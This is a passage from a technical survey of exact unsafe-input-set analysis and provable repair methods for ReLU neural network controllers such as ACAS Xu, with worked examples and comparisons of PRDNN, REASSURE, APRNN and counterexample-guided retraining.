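Yang and colleagues write that the worst violation lies at a corner of a piece. This is correct if $U$ has only one inequality, but it can fail if there are more. Suppose a piece's outputs form a line segment. One end is on the first boundary and 2 inside the second, and the other end is 2 inside the first and on the second. Both ends are at distance 0 from a safe output, but the midpoint is 1 inside both boundaries, so it is at distance 1.

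To find the failure nearest to a normal operating point $x_0$, an engineer can minimize the distance from $x_0$ to each piece and take the smallest result. Each minimization is a linear program if distance means the largest change in any one input, and a quadratic program if it means straight-line distance. In the example, the nearest failure to $(0, 0)$ is $(\tfrac12, 0)$, at a straight-line distance of $\tfrac12$. A verifier could instead have returned the counterexample $(1, 1)$, which is almost three times as far away. If the inputs have different units, such as feet and radians, the engineer must first decide how many feet to treat as equivalent to one radian.

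A complete verifier can also answer both questions without the set by repeating its check with a stricter threshold or a smaller box around $x_0$. But it must start again for every new operating point, while the stored pieces can be reused for any number of them.

### Separate failure regions

A program can count the separate failure regions by treating each unsafe piece as a node in a graph and linking two nodes if their pieces share a point. Checking each pair takes one linear program. Each piece is convex and therefore connected, so each connected group of nodes corresponds to exactly one connected failure region.

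The three pieces in the example form a single region, because the middle one shares an edge with each of the others. If the safe outputs were those from $\tfrac12$ to $1\tfrac12$ instead, there would be seven pieces in two regions, four where the output is too low and three where it is too high. An engineer who found a counterexample in one region and corrected the network only on nearby inputs could leave the other region unchanged.

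Yang and colleagues did not report how many connected regions the 104 pieces of their 2020 ACAS Xu set form. Checking which pairs of pieces touch would take at most 5,356 small linear programs, and comparing bounding boxes first would rule out many pairs. Pieces that touch at a single point count as connected under this definition, so an engineer may prefer to link only pieces that share a facet.

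### Reading plots and piece counts

A two-dimensional plot of a five-dimensional set usually shows its projection. A point is marked unsafe if any values of the three inputs not plotted make it unsafe, so the set can look much larger than it is. Suppose five inputs each run from 0 to 1, and the network fails exactly when the last three are all at most 0.1. Only 0.1% of the input space is unsafe, but the projection onto the first two inputs fills the entire square.

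The same thing happens in the two-neuron example. The unsafe set's projection onto $x_2$ covers the full range, although 68.75% of the square is safe. An engineer can avoid this by shading each point according to the share of values of the hidden inputs that are unsafe there. An engineer can also fix the hidden inputs and plot a slice, but one slice can miss failures at other values.

In a plot of outputs, the area of a region does not show how much of the input space maps to it. In the example, a quarter of the input square maps to the single output 0.

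The number of pieces does not measure the size of the set either. In the example, raising the unsafe threshold from 1 to $1\tfrac12$ cuts the set's area by more than half, but the set still has three pieces. Many small pieces can also matter together. In Li and colleagues' comparison, ProbStar dropped every branch with a probability below 1 in 100,000, yet its interval for ACAS Xu network 2,9 was 12 percentage points wide.

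### Merging pieces and describing them

Some neighbouring pieces can be merged without changing the set. To test two pieces, a program keeps only the inequalities of each piece that the other also satisfies. These inequalities define a polytope that contains both pieces. If it contains nothing else, it can replace them.

The unsafe set of the earlier six-neuron network consisted of two triangles:

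$$\tfrac12 \le x \le y \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12 \le y \le x \le 1.$$

The test discards $x \le y$ and $y \le x$ and keeps the other four inequalities, which define the square with both inputs between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The square's area is $\tfrac14$, equal to the combined area of the two triangles, so the merger is exact.

In the two-neuron example, applying the test to the middle and upper pieces gives a triangle of area 2. The two pieces have a total area of only 1, so merging them would wrongly mark safe inputs as unsafe. Even when a merge is exact, the program should keep the original pieces, because the network may apply a different affine map on each and the search for the worst violation uses those maps.

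A short description may be possible even when the pieces can't be merged. The unsafe set of the two-neuron network is the part of the square where

$$x_1 \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{or} \quad x_1 + |x_2| \ge 1.$$

This rule is exact, and an engineer could use it to decide when to switch to a backup controller. The first condition alone covers 80% of the unsafe area without including any safe input.

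With five inputs, a rule this simple may not exist, but a box is always easy to state as a range for each input. If the box lies inside the unsafe set, every input in it fails. If it surrounds a failure region, that failure can't occur outside the box. For ACAS Xu, the engineer would undo any rescaling of the network's inputs and state the ranges in feet, degrees and feet per second.

Marzari and colleagues use a sampling-based method to describe safe regions as boxes. For one network, the method returned 252 boxes. An exact count found unsafe inputs in only two of them, and those inputs made up less than 0.05% of each box.

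## How is the set used to retrain a network?

An engineer who knows where a network fails will usually want to repair it, which means changing the trained network so that it satisfies the property while otherwise behaving much as before. In 2021, Yang and colleagues proposed a way to do this by turning the unsafe input set into training examples:

1. Compute the unsafe input set for every property.
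2. Take the vertices (corners) of each unsafe piece and run the network on them.
3. For each unsafe output, find the nearest safe output.
4. Train the network to give the safe outputs at those corners.
5. Go back to step 1, and stop when the unsafe set is empty.

If the exact computation in step 1 finds no unsafe input, the network is guaranteed to satisfy every property on the list, however crude the training was. The training determines how many rounds the loop takes and how much of the network's other behaviour changes.

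The corners of each piece are natural training examples. The network is affine on the piece, so every output there is a weighted average of the outputs at the corners. But this holds only for the current weights, which training changes.

Safe corners also don't guarantee a safe interior. Suppose a network outputs three scores, and an output is unsafe if the first score is the highest. After training, the network might map two corners of a piece to $(1, 1.1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1.1)$, which are both safe. If the network is still affine between them, it maps their midpoint to $(1, 0.55, 0.55)$, which is unsafe. The next round would find this input because it recomputes the whole set.

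### Finding the nearest safe output

As in the search for the worst violation, let $U = \{y : Hy \le h\}$ with each row $H_r$ scaled to length 1. The nearest safe output lies just across the nearest boundary. If $r$ is the row with the smallest value of $h_r - H_r y$, the step to the boundary and the training target are

$$\Delta y = (h_r - H_r y)\,H_r^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \hat y = y + (1 + \varepsilon)\,\Delta y,$$

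where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that carries the target slightly past the boundary.

Under ACAS Xu property 2, for example, an output is unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the highest score. The target lowers that score and raises the second-highest score, each by half the gap between them plus the small margin. The other three scores stay the same. In network 2,1, the second-highest score was usually the one for "strong right". Yang and colleagues found that the repair changed the "strong right" score the most.

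### Two ways to train on the corners

The 2021 version of the method adds the corrected corners to the original training data, along with corners of safe regions, which keep their existing outputs. It then trains the network in the usual way. The loop stops only when the unsafe set is empty and the network's performance is above a chosen threshold.

In 2022, Yang and colleagues instead built the distances to safety into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and biases, and $x_{kj}$ for corner $j$ of unsafe piece $k$, the loss for one property is

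$$L_u(\theta) = \sum_k \sum_j \min_{\hat y \notin U} \lVert f_\theta(x_{kj}) - \hat y \rVert.$$

Training on $L_u$ alone needs no training data, which helps when the original data are not public. If data are available, one can add the ordinary training loss $L_c(\theta) = \sum_i \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - t_i \rVert$, where $t_i$ is the desired output for input $x_i$, and minimize

$$\lambda L_u(\theta) + (1 - \lambda) L_c(\theta), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

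Yang and colleagues call this "minimal repair", but they don't prove that the change is as small as possible. They define the problem as finding the smallest change in the weights, whereas $L_c$ measures errors on the training data.

### The loss on the two-neuron network

In the two-neuron example, the output is $y = h_1 + h_2$, and outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. The distance from an unsafe output to safety is therefore $y - 1$.

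| Neurons that are on | Corners of the unsafe piece | Outputs | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (½, ½), (1, 1), (1, −1), (½, −½) | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| first only | (½, ½), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| second only | (½, −½), (1, −1), (0, −1) | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |

The loss is 4. Only the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ contribute to it. Each is at a distance of 1 and counts twice because two pieces share it. The loss therefore depends partly on how the linear regions divide the unsafe set, and a corner shared by many pieces influences training more than one that belongs to a single piece.

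Suppose that training can change only one number, $w$, which multiplies both output weights, so that $y = w(h_1 + h_2)$. The network starts at $w = 1$. For $w$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the loss at the same corners is

$$4(2w - 1),$$

which falls to zero at $w = \tfrac12$. The largest output is then exactly 1, which is still unsafe, and this is why the target needs a margin. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the target for the two worst corners is $2 - 1.02 = 0.98$, and the network reaches it at $w = 0.49$. No output in the square is now higher than 0.98, so the unsafe set is empty.

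This repair also cuts every positive safe output by 51%. At the input $(0.4, 0)$, for example, the output falls from 0.8, which was already safe, to 0.392. No choice of weights could have corrected the unsafe outputs and kept all the safe ones. The function would have to bend where the output reaches 1, but each of the two neurons bends it along only one straight line, and the safe outputs already need both bends. A network with hundreds of neurons has more freedom to change its unsafe outputs without changing the safe ones.

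Adding the training loss can prevent the repair altogether. Take $n$ training inputs spread evenly over the square, with the original outputs as the desired ones. The average output is $\tfrac23$, so $L_c = \tfrac23 n(1 - w)$. With equal weight on the two losses, the total is

$$\tfrac12\left[4(2w - 1) + \tfrac23 n(1 - w)\right].$$

If $n > 12$, this total is smallest at $w = 1$, so training leaves the network as unsafe as it was. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the network close to its original behaviour can hinder the repair. They tried six settings for each network, combining two learning rates with three values of $\lambda$, and reported the best result.

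### Results on ACAS Xu

Yang and colleagues repaired the 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated at least one of the properties that apply to them. Some earlier papers count 36 unsafe networks, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding errors. The repair ran for at most 100 rounds, each consisting of one exact analysis and 200 passes of training.

The original training data were not available, so Yang and colleagues drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs uniformly from the networks' input range and labelled them using the original networks. Accuracy here means the share of test inputs on which the repaired network agrees with the original, so an unrepaired network scores 100% by definition.

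They compared their method with ART, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) introduced to train networks that provably satisfy a property. ART trains on an over-approximation of the network's outputs, so its loss can penalize outputs the network never produces. An optional refinement step tightens the over-approximation.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
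|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% | 99.92% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% | 99.92% |
| Exact sets, corner loss only | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% | 100% |
| Exact sets, with training loss | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% | 100% |

A mean accuracy of 99.74% means the advisory changed on about 13 of the 5,000 test inputs. The slightly higher figure in the last row may come from choosing the best of six settings, since the method in the row above used only one.

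For 33 of the networks, repair with exact sets took between 7 and 230 seconds, with a mean of 65.5. ART averaged 71.4 seconds, or 89.2 with refinement. The other two networks, 1,9 and 2,9, have properties that cover a much larger range of inputs. Repairing them with exact sets took 7,173 and 3,635 seconds, which together is five times as long as the other 33 combined. ART took only 66 and 72 seconds for these two.

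The accuracy is high partly because most of the unsafe networks violate property 2, which concerns the highest score, while the advisory depends on the lowest. A repair can correct every violation of property 2 without changing any advisory. The uniform test inputs also contain few close encounters, so a harmful change there would barely affect the average. Yang and colleagues checked for such a change in network 2,1 by plotting its outputs on the inputs of properties 3 and 4, which it already satisfied. The exact repair hardly changed those outputs, but ART changed them throughout.

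A separate test supports the finding that ART loses accuracy. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that ART made all 45 ACAS Xu networks safe, with a mean accuracy of 94.4% on the 36 that had been unsafe and 94.3% on the nine that were already safe. ART therefore lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points even on networks that needed no repair.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from using exact sets. ART also has a different loss and training procedure, and Yang and colleagues ran it with its default settings. In some of their runs, its accuracy fell early on below 20%, the rate expected from random guessing among five advisories, and then recovered. The best evidence that tighter sets help is the comparison within ART, where refinement raised the mean accuracy from 94.87% to 96.23%.

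According to the instructions for *Veritex*, two runs of the repair may produce different safe networks, and adding the training loss lengthens the repair of all 35 networks by about a quarter, or 70 minutes.

### Results on HorizontalCAS

Yang and colleagues tested the 2021 version on HorizontalCAS, whose training data are public. They trained 45 networks and wrote three properties modelled on those of ACAS Xu. Eleven networks violated at least one property, and the loop repaired all eleven in 2 to 14 rounds. Nine of the repairs took less than a minute, and the longest took 18 minutes.

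Accuracy here means agreement with the correct advisories in the data. It rose by up to 2.25 percentage points for ten of the networks and fell by 0.31 points for the other. There was no comparison with networks trained for longer without the corrected corners, so part of the gain may come from the extra training alone.

Two of the three properties look doubtful. As printed, all three forbid the network to give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. This makes sense for the first property, where the intruder is far away and slow. In the other two, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead. HorizontalCAS selects the advisory with the highest score, so giving "clear of conflict" the lowest score seems reasonable in those two cases, at least when the intruder is approaching. The ACAS Xu networks select the lowest score, and the properties may follow that convention instead. The experiment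 shows that the loop can enforce given properties, but it is weak evidence that the repaired networks are safer in close encounters.

### Repairing a controller that learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards rather than a table of correct outputs, so there is no obvious way to train it on corrected corners. Yang and colleagues instead start one simulated run from each corner, which is an unsafe state, and penalize every unsafe action in that run. The controller then trains on a mixture of these runs and its earlier experience.

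The test case was a rocket that has to land on a moving barge. The controller has nine inputs, five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and three outputs that control the main engine's power, its angle and the side thrusters. Two properties require the engine's angle or the side thrusters to counteract the tilt when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side and is turning further that way. The outputs pass through the tanh function, which is not piecewise linear. But tanh keeps the sign of its input, and the properties concern only signs, so the exact analysis can stop just before tanh.

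Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe controllers five times each. All 15 runs produced a safe controller after two to six rounds, in 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 runs and fell in the other four. The researchers describe the decreases as trivial, but the largest was 16.5%, close to their limit of 20%.

Exact analysis needs a bounded input set, but some of the rocket's inputs, such as its speed, have no natural limit. Yang and colleagues used the range of states that the original controller had visited during training. The guarantee therefore does not cover a repaired controller that leaves this range.

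### Is the whole set necessary?

Counterexample-guided repair uses a few individual unsafe inputs instead of the complete set. It finds an unsafe input, retrains the network to correct its output there, and repeats until a verifier finds no more. The final network has the same guarantee as one repaired with complete sets, because a complete verifier also rules out every violation. Complete sets provide more information in each round, which may make the repair faster or preserve more of the original behaviour.

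Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, describe a tool of this kind. It first defines a function that is negative exactly when an input violates the property, and uses a general-purpose optimizer to search for its minimum. For each violating input $x_i$ that it finds, the tool adds the penalty

$$\mu_i \max\bigl(0, -s(f_\theta(x_i))\bigr)$$

to the original training loss, where $s$ is the function in question. The weight $\mu_i$ starts at 1 and doubles whenever retraining fails to correct the input. The tool calls a verifier only when the optimizer finds no more violations, so it typically uses this slow step just once.

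SpecRepair solved 28 of 36 ACAS Xu repair problems in a test with a limit of three hours per problem. Its median accuracy was 99.5%, again measured as agreement with the original network on uniform samples, and its median time was 573 seconds. It failed on the problems that involve the large input ranges of networks 1,9 and 2,9, the two networks that took longest with exact sets. Another tool in the test, nRepair, solved 29 problems in a median of 10 seconds, but its median accuracy was 87.6%.

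Repair with exact sets did better on these networks, succeeding in all 35 cases and taking about a minute on average for the easier networks. But the two teams used different computers and training procedures, and their lists of problems were not identical. Two of SpecRepair's eight failures occurred because its verifier gave no conclusive result, and a newer verifier might give one. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, solvers had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days.

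Counterexamples have a clear advantage when a network has many inputs. SpecRepair also corrected all 100 failures in a test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels. A 784-dimensional box has $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$, so no method could store them all.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) compares two versions of the same verifier for repairing ACAS Xu networks, one that stops at the first counterexample and one that searches for the worst. The worst counterexamples more often led to a repair in fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that the version that stopped early was usually faster overall. A complete set contains more information than the worst counterexample but generally takes even longer to compute. None of these papers compares complete sets with single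 counterexamples using the same networks and training method, so the benefit of the full set remains unmeasured.

Exact reachability can also guide training without listing any unsafe pieces. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* warns that correcting individual counterexamples can make other inputs unsafe. Its method scales the input set by a factor $r$ and finds the smallest factor, $r^*$, at which the network produces an unsafe output. The original input set is safe exactly when $r^* > 1$, so training minimizes $1 - r^*$.

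For the two-neuron network with the multiplier $w$, the largest output on the scaled square is $2rw$. Setting this equal to 1 gives $r^* = 1/(2w)$. Like the corner loss, this loss starts at $\tfrac12$ and reaches zero at $w = \tfrac12$, but it doesn't depend on how many pieces share a corner.

In practice, the method trains on a simpler linear program that approximates $r^*$, and checks every five steps whether the network is safe. It repaired a test network of 240 neurons in 48 seconds, while an earlier exact method took 27 minutes to repair one with 20 neurons and timed out at 30. The test networks had only two inputs. Training used only the safety loss, so the timings don't measure how well the method preserves the network's other behaviour.

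### Does the loop always end?

None of the retraining methods guarantees a safe network that still performs well on its task. Safety alone is often easy to achieve. If one fixed output satisfies all the properties, setting the last layer's weights to zero and its biases to that output makes the network safe but useless, because it gives the same output for every input.

Boetius and colleagues studied whether counterexample-guided repair must end, assuming that each round fully corrects all the counterexamples found so far. They prove that repair ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons if the verifier always returns the worst violation. They also construct a network with an unbounded input set for which repair can go on forever. They leave the question open for whole networks with bounded inputs, which include ACAS Xu.

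Retraining on arbitrary counterexamples can go on forever, even with a very simple model. Let $f(x) = \theta - x$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and let negative outputs be unsafe, so that a safe model needs $\theta \ge 1$. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0 and each round sets it to the smallest value that corrects all the counterexamples found so far. A verifier could return $\tfrac16$, then $\tfrac14$, then $\tfrac3{10}$, and continue with values that approach $\tfrac12$. Each is a real violation for the current $\theta$, but $\theta$ stays below $\tfrac12$ and the model never becomes safe.

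In this example, one round of retraining is enough with the complete unsafe set. At $\theta = 0$, the set is the interval from 0 to 1, and correcting its right-hand end gives $\theta = 1$. That end point is also the worst counterexample, so a verifier that returns only that point needs one round too.

These proofs do not apply to the loop of Yang and colleagues. Their training takes small steps to reduce the loss and may not correct every corner within a round. The 2022 version also builds its loss only from the latest unsafe set, so a later round can undo an earlier correction. Their limit of 100 rounds ensures that the program stops, but the network may still be unsafe at that point. Even so, the loop succeeded in all the published runs on ACAS Xu, HorizontalCAS and the rocket lander. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) similarly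 reports that repair with single counterexamples has often worked, despite having no general guarantee of ending.

Repairing one property never broke another on HorizontalCAS, but it occasionally did on the rocket lander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lander's new violations arose because its two properties require opposite actions in neighbouring ranges of states. The loop detected these violations because it rechecks every property in each round. It cannot detect harm to behaviour that no property describes, and only the test of accuracy or reward protects against such harm.

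Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also object to retraining in general because it changes a controller everywhere and so can introduce new failures. They add that methods like that of Yang and colleagues correct one decision at a time, which is not enough when no action at that moment is safe. For example, a car may already be going too fast to avoid an obstacle, and the controller should have braked several steps earlier. Their method searches backward for that earlier decision and changes the controller only in the affected parts of its input space. They prove that the procedure always ends, although it may not find a repair. It applies to controllers that choose one fixed action for each cell of a grid, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks.

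## Can a network be repaired region by region with a guarantee?

Retraining on the corners of unsafe pieces requires a new analysis after every round. The network may no longer be affine between the corners, and even if it is, safe outputs at the corners can average to an unsafe one. A repair method that prevents both problems can guarantee that a whole region is safe by correcting its corners.

### Why the corners can be enough

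Suppose the network is affine on a polytope with corners $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and the safe outputs form a convex set $Y$. Every point $x$ of the polytope is a weighted average of the corners, and an affine map preserves weighted averages:

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(v_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \;\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

A convex set contains every weighted average of its points, so if all the $f(v_i)$ lie in $Y$, then $f(x)$ does too. A finite list of constraints therefore covers infinitely many inputs.

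The argument works only if the set of safe outputs is convex, but for several ACAS Xu properties the convex set is the unsafe one. Property 2, for example, holds if any one of four scores is at least as high as the score for "clear of conflict", so its safe set is a union of four half-spaces. To use the argument, an engineer has to pick one of the four scores, such as "strong right", for each region and require that score to be at least as high as "clear of conflict". Any repair that does this satisfies the property, but a poor choice of score can make the repair larger than necessary or impossible.

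### Fixing the regions and changing the values

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduces PRDNN, a method based on this argument. In an ordinary ReLU network, each hidden weight affects both the output within a region and the position of the region's boundaries. PRDNN separates these effects by making two copies of the network. The activation channel only determines which neurons are on, and the value channel computes the output. Each neuron in the value channel outputs its weighted sum, even if negative, when the matching neuron in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero otherwise.

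The repair changes one layer of the value channel, so the linear regions stay where they were. With the on/off states fixed, the later layers only multiply by known matrices and add known biases. The new output at an input $x$ is therefore exactly

$$f'(x) = f(x) + J_x \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ lists the changes to the layer's weights and biases and $J_x$ is a matrix of known numbers. The algorithm computes every linear region in the property's input set and requires a safe output at each corner. It then solves a linear program for the smallest $\Delta$, measured by the largest single change or by the sum of all changes. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value channel can meet the constraints.

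Suppose the two-neuron network, with $y = h_1 + h_2$, must output at most 0.98. If we repair the first layer with a linear program that minimizes the largest change to any weight or bias, each of the four weights moves 0.34 closer to zero and both biases drop from 0 to $-0.34$.

| Neurons that are on | Old output | New output | Highest new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | $2x_1$ | $1.32x_1 - 0.68$ | 0.64 |
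| first only | $x_1 + x_2$ | $0.66(x_1 + x_2) - 0.34$ | 0.98 |
| second only | $x_1 - x_2$ | $0.66(x_1 - x_2) - 0.34$ | 0.98 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every output is now safe, but the function has jumps, which an ordinary ReLU network can't have. At $(1, 1)$ it gives 0.64 on one side of the boundary and 0.98 on the other. The algorithm must therefore constrain a shared corner once for each region it belongs to.

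The smallest change in the weights also may not produce the smallest change in the outputs. At $(0.4, 0)$, the repair lowers the output from 0.8 to $-0.152$. Scaling every output by 0.49, as in the retraining example, would lower it only to 0.392 and cause no jumps, but would change each first-layer weight by 0.51.

PRDNN requires all the linear regions in the input set, including the safe ones, because changing a layer can affect any of them. It doesn't require identifying which regions are unsafe. It guarantees nothing about the network's outputs for inputs outside the set.

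The software that Sotoudeh and Thakur used to find linear regions handles only lines and planes, although these can lie in a higher-dimensional space. In one test, they repaired a digit-recognition network, which had 784 inputs, along 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it. The linear regions on these lines had 16,024 endpoints. Repairing the second layer took 11 minutes and raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5% to 62.4%, while accuracy on clear images fell by 2.4 percentage points.

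### Adding a patch to each faulty region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, present REASSURE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small ReLU network for each linear region that contains unsafe inputs. For a region $A = \{x : a_i x \le b_i, \; i = 1, \dots, q\}$, it first finds an affine correction $p(x) = cx + d$ that makes $f + p$ safe throughout $A$ and keeps the largest correction on $A$ as small as possible.

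This is a linear program if one lists the corners of $A$, but in high dimensions there may be too many to list. Fu and Li avoid listing them by using duality, which replaces the maximum of a linear function over $A$ with the minimum of a second linear program written directly in terms of the inequalities that define $A$.

The correction then has to fade out beyond $A$. For this, REASSURE builds a support function from ReLU neurons:

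$$g_A(x) = \max\Bigl(0, \; \sum_{i=1}^{q} s(b_i - a_i x) - q + 1\Bigr), \qquad s(t) = \max(0, \gamma t + 1) - \max(0, \gamma t).$$

The function $s$ is 1 when $t \ge 0$ and 0 when $t \le -1/\gamma$. So $g_A$ is 1 on $A$ and drops to 0 once an input breaks any inequality by $1/\gamma$. The complete patch is

$$h_A(x) = \max(0, \; p(x) + K g_A(x) - K) - \max(0, \; -p(x) + K g_A(x) - K),$$

where $K$ is at least as large as $|p(x)|$ anywhere in the domain. On $A$ the patch equals $p$, and where $g_A = 0$ it is zero. A narrow border strip lies between, which keeps the repaired function continuous.

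Fu and Li illustrate the method on the network $f(x) = \max(0, x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + \max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and safe outputs from 0 to 2. The only faulty region is the one with both neurons on, where $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The correction they print, $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, fails at one of the region's four corners:

| Corner | Original output | With the printed correction | With the output scaled by ⅔ |
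|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 (unsafe) | 0 |

Scaling the output by two thirds satisfies the property at every corner, and its largest change to the output is 1, the same as for the printed correction. The error is in the example, since the printed correction violates the linear program's constraints.

Fu and Li prove two main claims about the patches. The first is locality, which means that a linear region that doesn't touch $A$ keeps its outputs, and a neighbouring region that was correct stays correct. The second is minimality, which means that the maximum change from the original network is at least as large for any other safe network that is affine on $A$ as it is for the patched network. Both claims require a large enough $\gamma$, and the paper gives no formula for how large.

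*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) adds that REASSURE can return an incorrect network when different requirements apply to the same region or to neighbouring regions.

REASSURE makes the most direct use of the complete unsafe input set. It repairs only the regions it is given, so enforcing a property requires first finding every region that contains an unsafe piece.

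Fu and Li tested this on a HorizontalCAS network with three inputs and 125 hidden neurons. The property required the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A separate tool found 87 faulty regions. To measure side effects, Fu and Li found 79 correct regions for the mirror-image property and checked whether each repair broke any of them. The network was 97.9% accurate before repair.

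| Regions repaired | Accuracy, REASSURE | Accuracy, PRDNN | Correct regions broken by PRDNN | Time, REASSURE | Time, PRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% | 4% | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 20 | 98.1% | 83.1% | 8% | 1.2 s | 6.0 s |
| 50 | 98.1% | 83.8% | 8% | 1.8 s | 14.9 s |
| 87 | 97.8% | 85.6% | 0% | 2.5 s | 26.0 s |

REASSURE broke none of the correct regions. The comparison puts PRDNN at a disadvantage because it was given constraints only for the faulty regions. Adding the corners of the correct regions to its linear program would have prevented it from breaking them. The timings show that the restriction to planes comes from the software for finding regions. When the three-dimensional regions were supplied, listing their corners took most of the time, and PRDNN's linear program took less than a second.

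The main drawback of REASSURE is the size of the repaired network. In this test, each patch added 66 parameters on average after redundant inequalities were removed, so 87 patches would add about 5,700 parameters to a network that had roughly 3,000. Tao and colleagues found much greater growth on image networks with 784 inputs. Repairing 500 regions of one network increased it from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and evaluating a single image then took a minute. Their formula, which includes redundant inequalities, implies that patching 104 regions of an ACAS Xu network would add about 190,000 parameters to the original 13,305.

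A local patch also doesn't help with similar inputs in other regions. Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to repair each of three networks on 100 foggy digits, and accuracy on other foggy digits did not improve.

### Forcing a polytope into one linear region

Tao and colleagues' own tool, APRNN, changes only the weights and biases of an ordinary network, so the repaired network keeps the same size and structure. The user supplies each polytope as a list of corners. APRNN then changes the network so that each polytope lies within a single linear region, rather than searching for the linear regions inside it.

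To do this, it picks a reference point for each polytope, records the activation pattern there, and requires every corner to have the same pattern. In the first layer, a neuron's sum is affine in the input, so if it has the same sign at every corner, it keeps that sign throughout the polytope. The inputs to the second layer are therefore affine on the polytope, and the same vertex argument applies to each layer up to the output. Safe outputs at the corners then guarantee safe outputs everywhere in the polytope.

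These conditions must stay linear in the unknown parameters, and if the weights of two layers were unknown, the output would contain products of unknowns. Each linear program therefore changes the weights of only one layer, along with the biases of that layer and all later ones. To change weights in several layers, APRNN solves several programs in turn. The earlier programs make the first layers affine on the polytopes, and the last one also imposes the property.

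A network with one input shows why correcting the corners alone would not work. Its output must lie between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two end points gave outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but the function bends at $x = 2$, where its output was 0.532. APRNN changed the neuron that causes the bend from $x - 2$ to $0.75x - 2.25$, which moved the bend to $x = 3$ and left the whole interval inside one region. Adjusting the output layer then brought the end points to 0.1 and 0.4 and everything between them into the safe range.

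Removing bends can be harmful if the polytopes are too large. If APRNN received the entire input square of the two-neuron network as one polytope, it could only return a network that is affine on the whole square. Supplying the four triangles separately would let it keep the existing bends.

APRNN can guarantee a property only if its polytopes cover the whole input set. It does not need the unsafe set, but the unsafe pieces would be convenient polytopes because the network is already affine on them. Repairing only these pieces could create violations elsewhere, so one would have to check the network again.

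The running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but that number doubles with each dimension added to a box. In a test that allowed 16 pixels of an image to vary, each box had 65,536 corners and the repair took 13,193 seconds.

### Repair from sampled inputs

PRDNN and APRNN fix the activation patterns before solving for the new weights. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, let the patterns vary and impose the property at a finite sample of inputs. They change one layer so as to minimize

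$$\sum_n \lVert f(x_n) - t_n \rVert^2 + \delta,$$

where $t_n$ is the desired output for sample $x_n$ and $\delta$ is the largest change to any weight or bias. A yes-or-no variable records the state of each neuron from the changed layer onward, separately for every sample. The result is a mixed-integer quadratic program. For a robot-arm network with 20 neurons per hidden layer, repairing the last hidden layer with 500 samples requires 10,000 such variables. Repairing the output layer requires none, but Majd and colleagues found that this sometimes leaves no feasible solution.

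Including the training error in the objective helps preserve the network's other behaviour. But the guarantee covers only the samples, and the bend in APRNN's one-input example shows what can go wrong between them. A verifier would still have to check the repaired network. The complete unsafe set would make it easier to choose samples from every unsafe piece, but it would not extend the guarantee to the inputs between samples.

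### Four repairs of the same ACAS Xu network

Researchers have tested PRDNN, APRNN and the sampling method on network 2,9, which handles encounters where the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds. Property 8 allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" over a large range of inputs, and the network violates it.

| Method | Inputs with a guarantee | Repair time |
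|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | ten two-dimensional slices | 21 s |
| APRNN, local repair | 24 five-dimensional boxes | 56 s |
| APRNN, global repair | the full input sets of five properties | 102 s |
| Sampling | the sampled violations | not reported |

Sotoudeh and Thakur used slices because they could not compute the five-dimensional regions. They chose ten planes at random from those that contain violations, which gave more than 150,000 corners. A repair was feasible only in the output layer. Changing that layer leaves every activation pattern the same, so the result is still an ordinary ReLU network and the separate activation channel was unnecessary.

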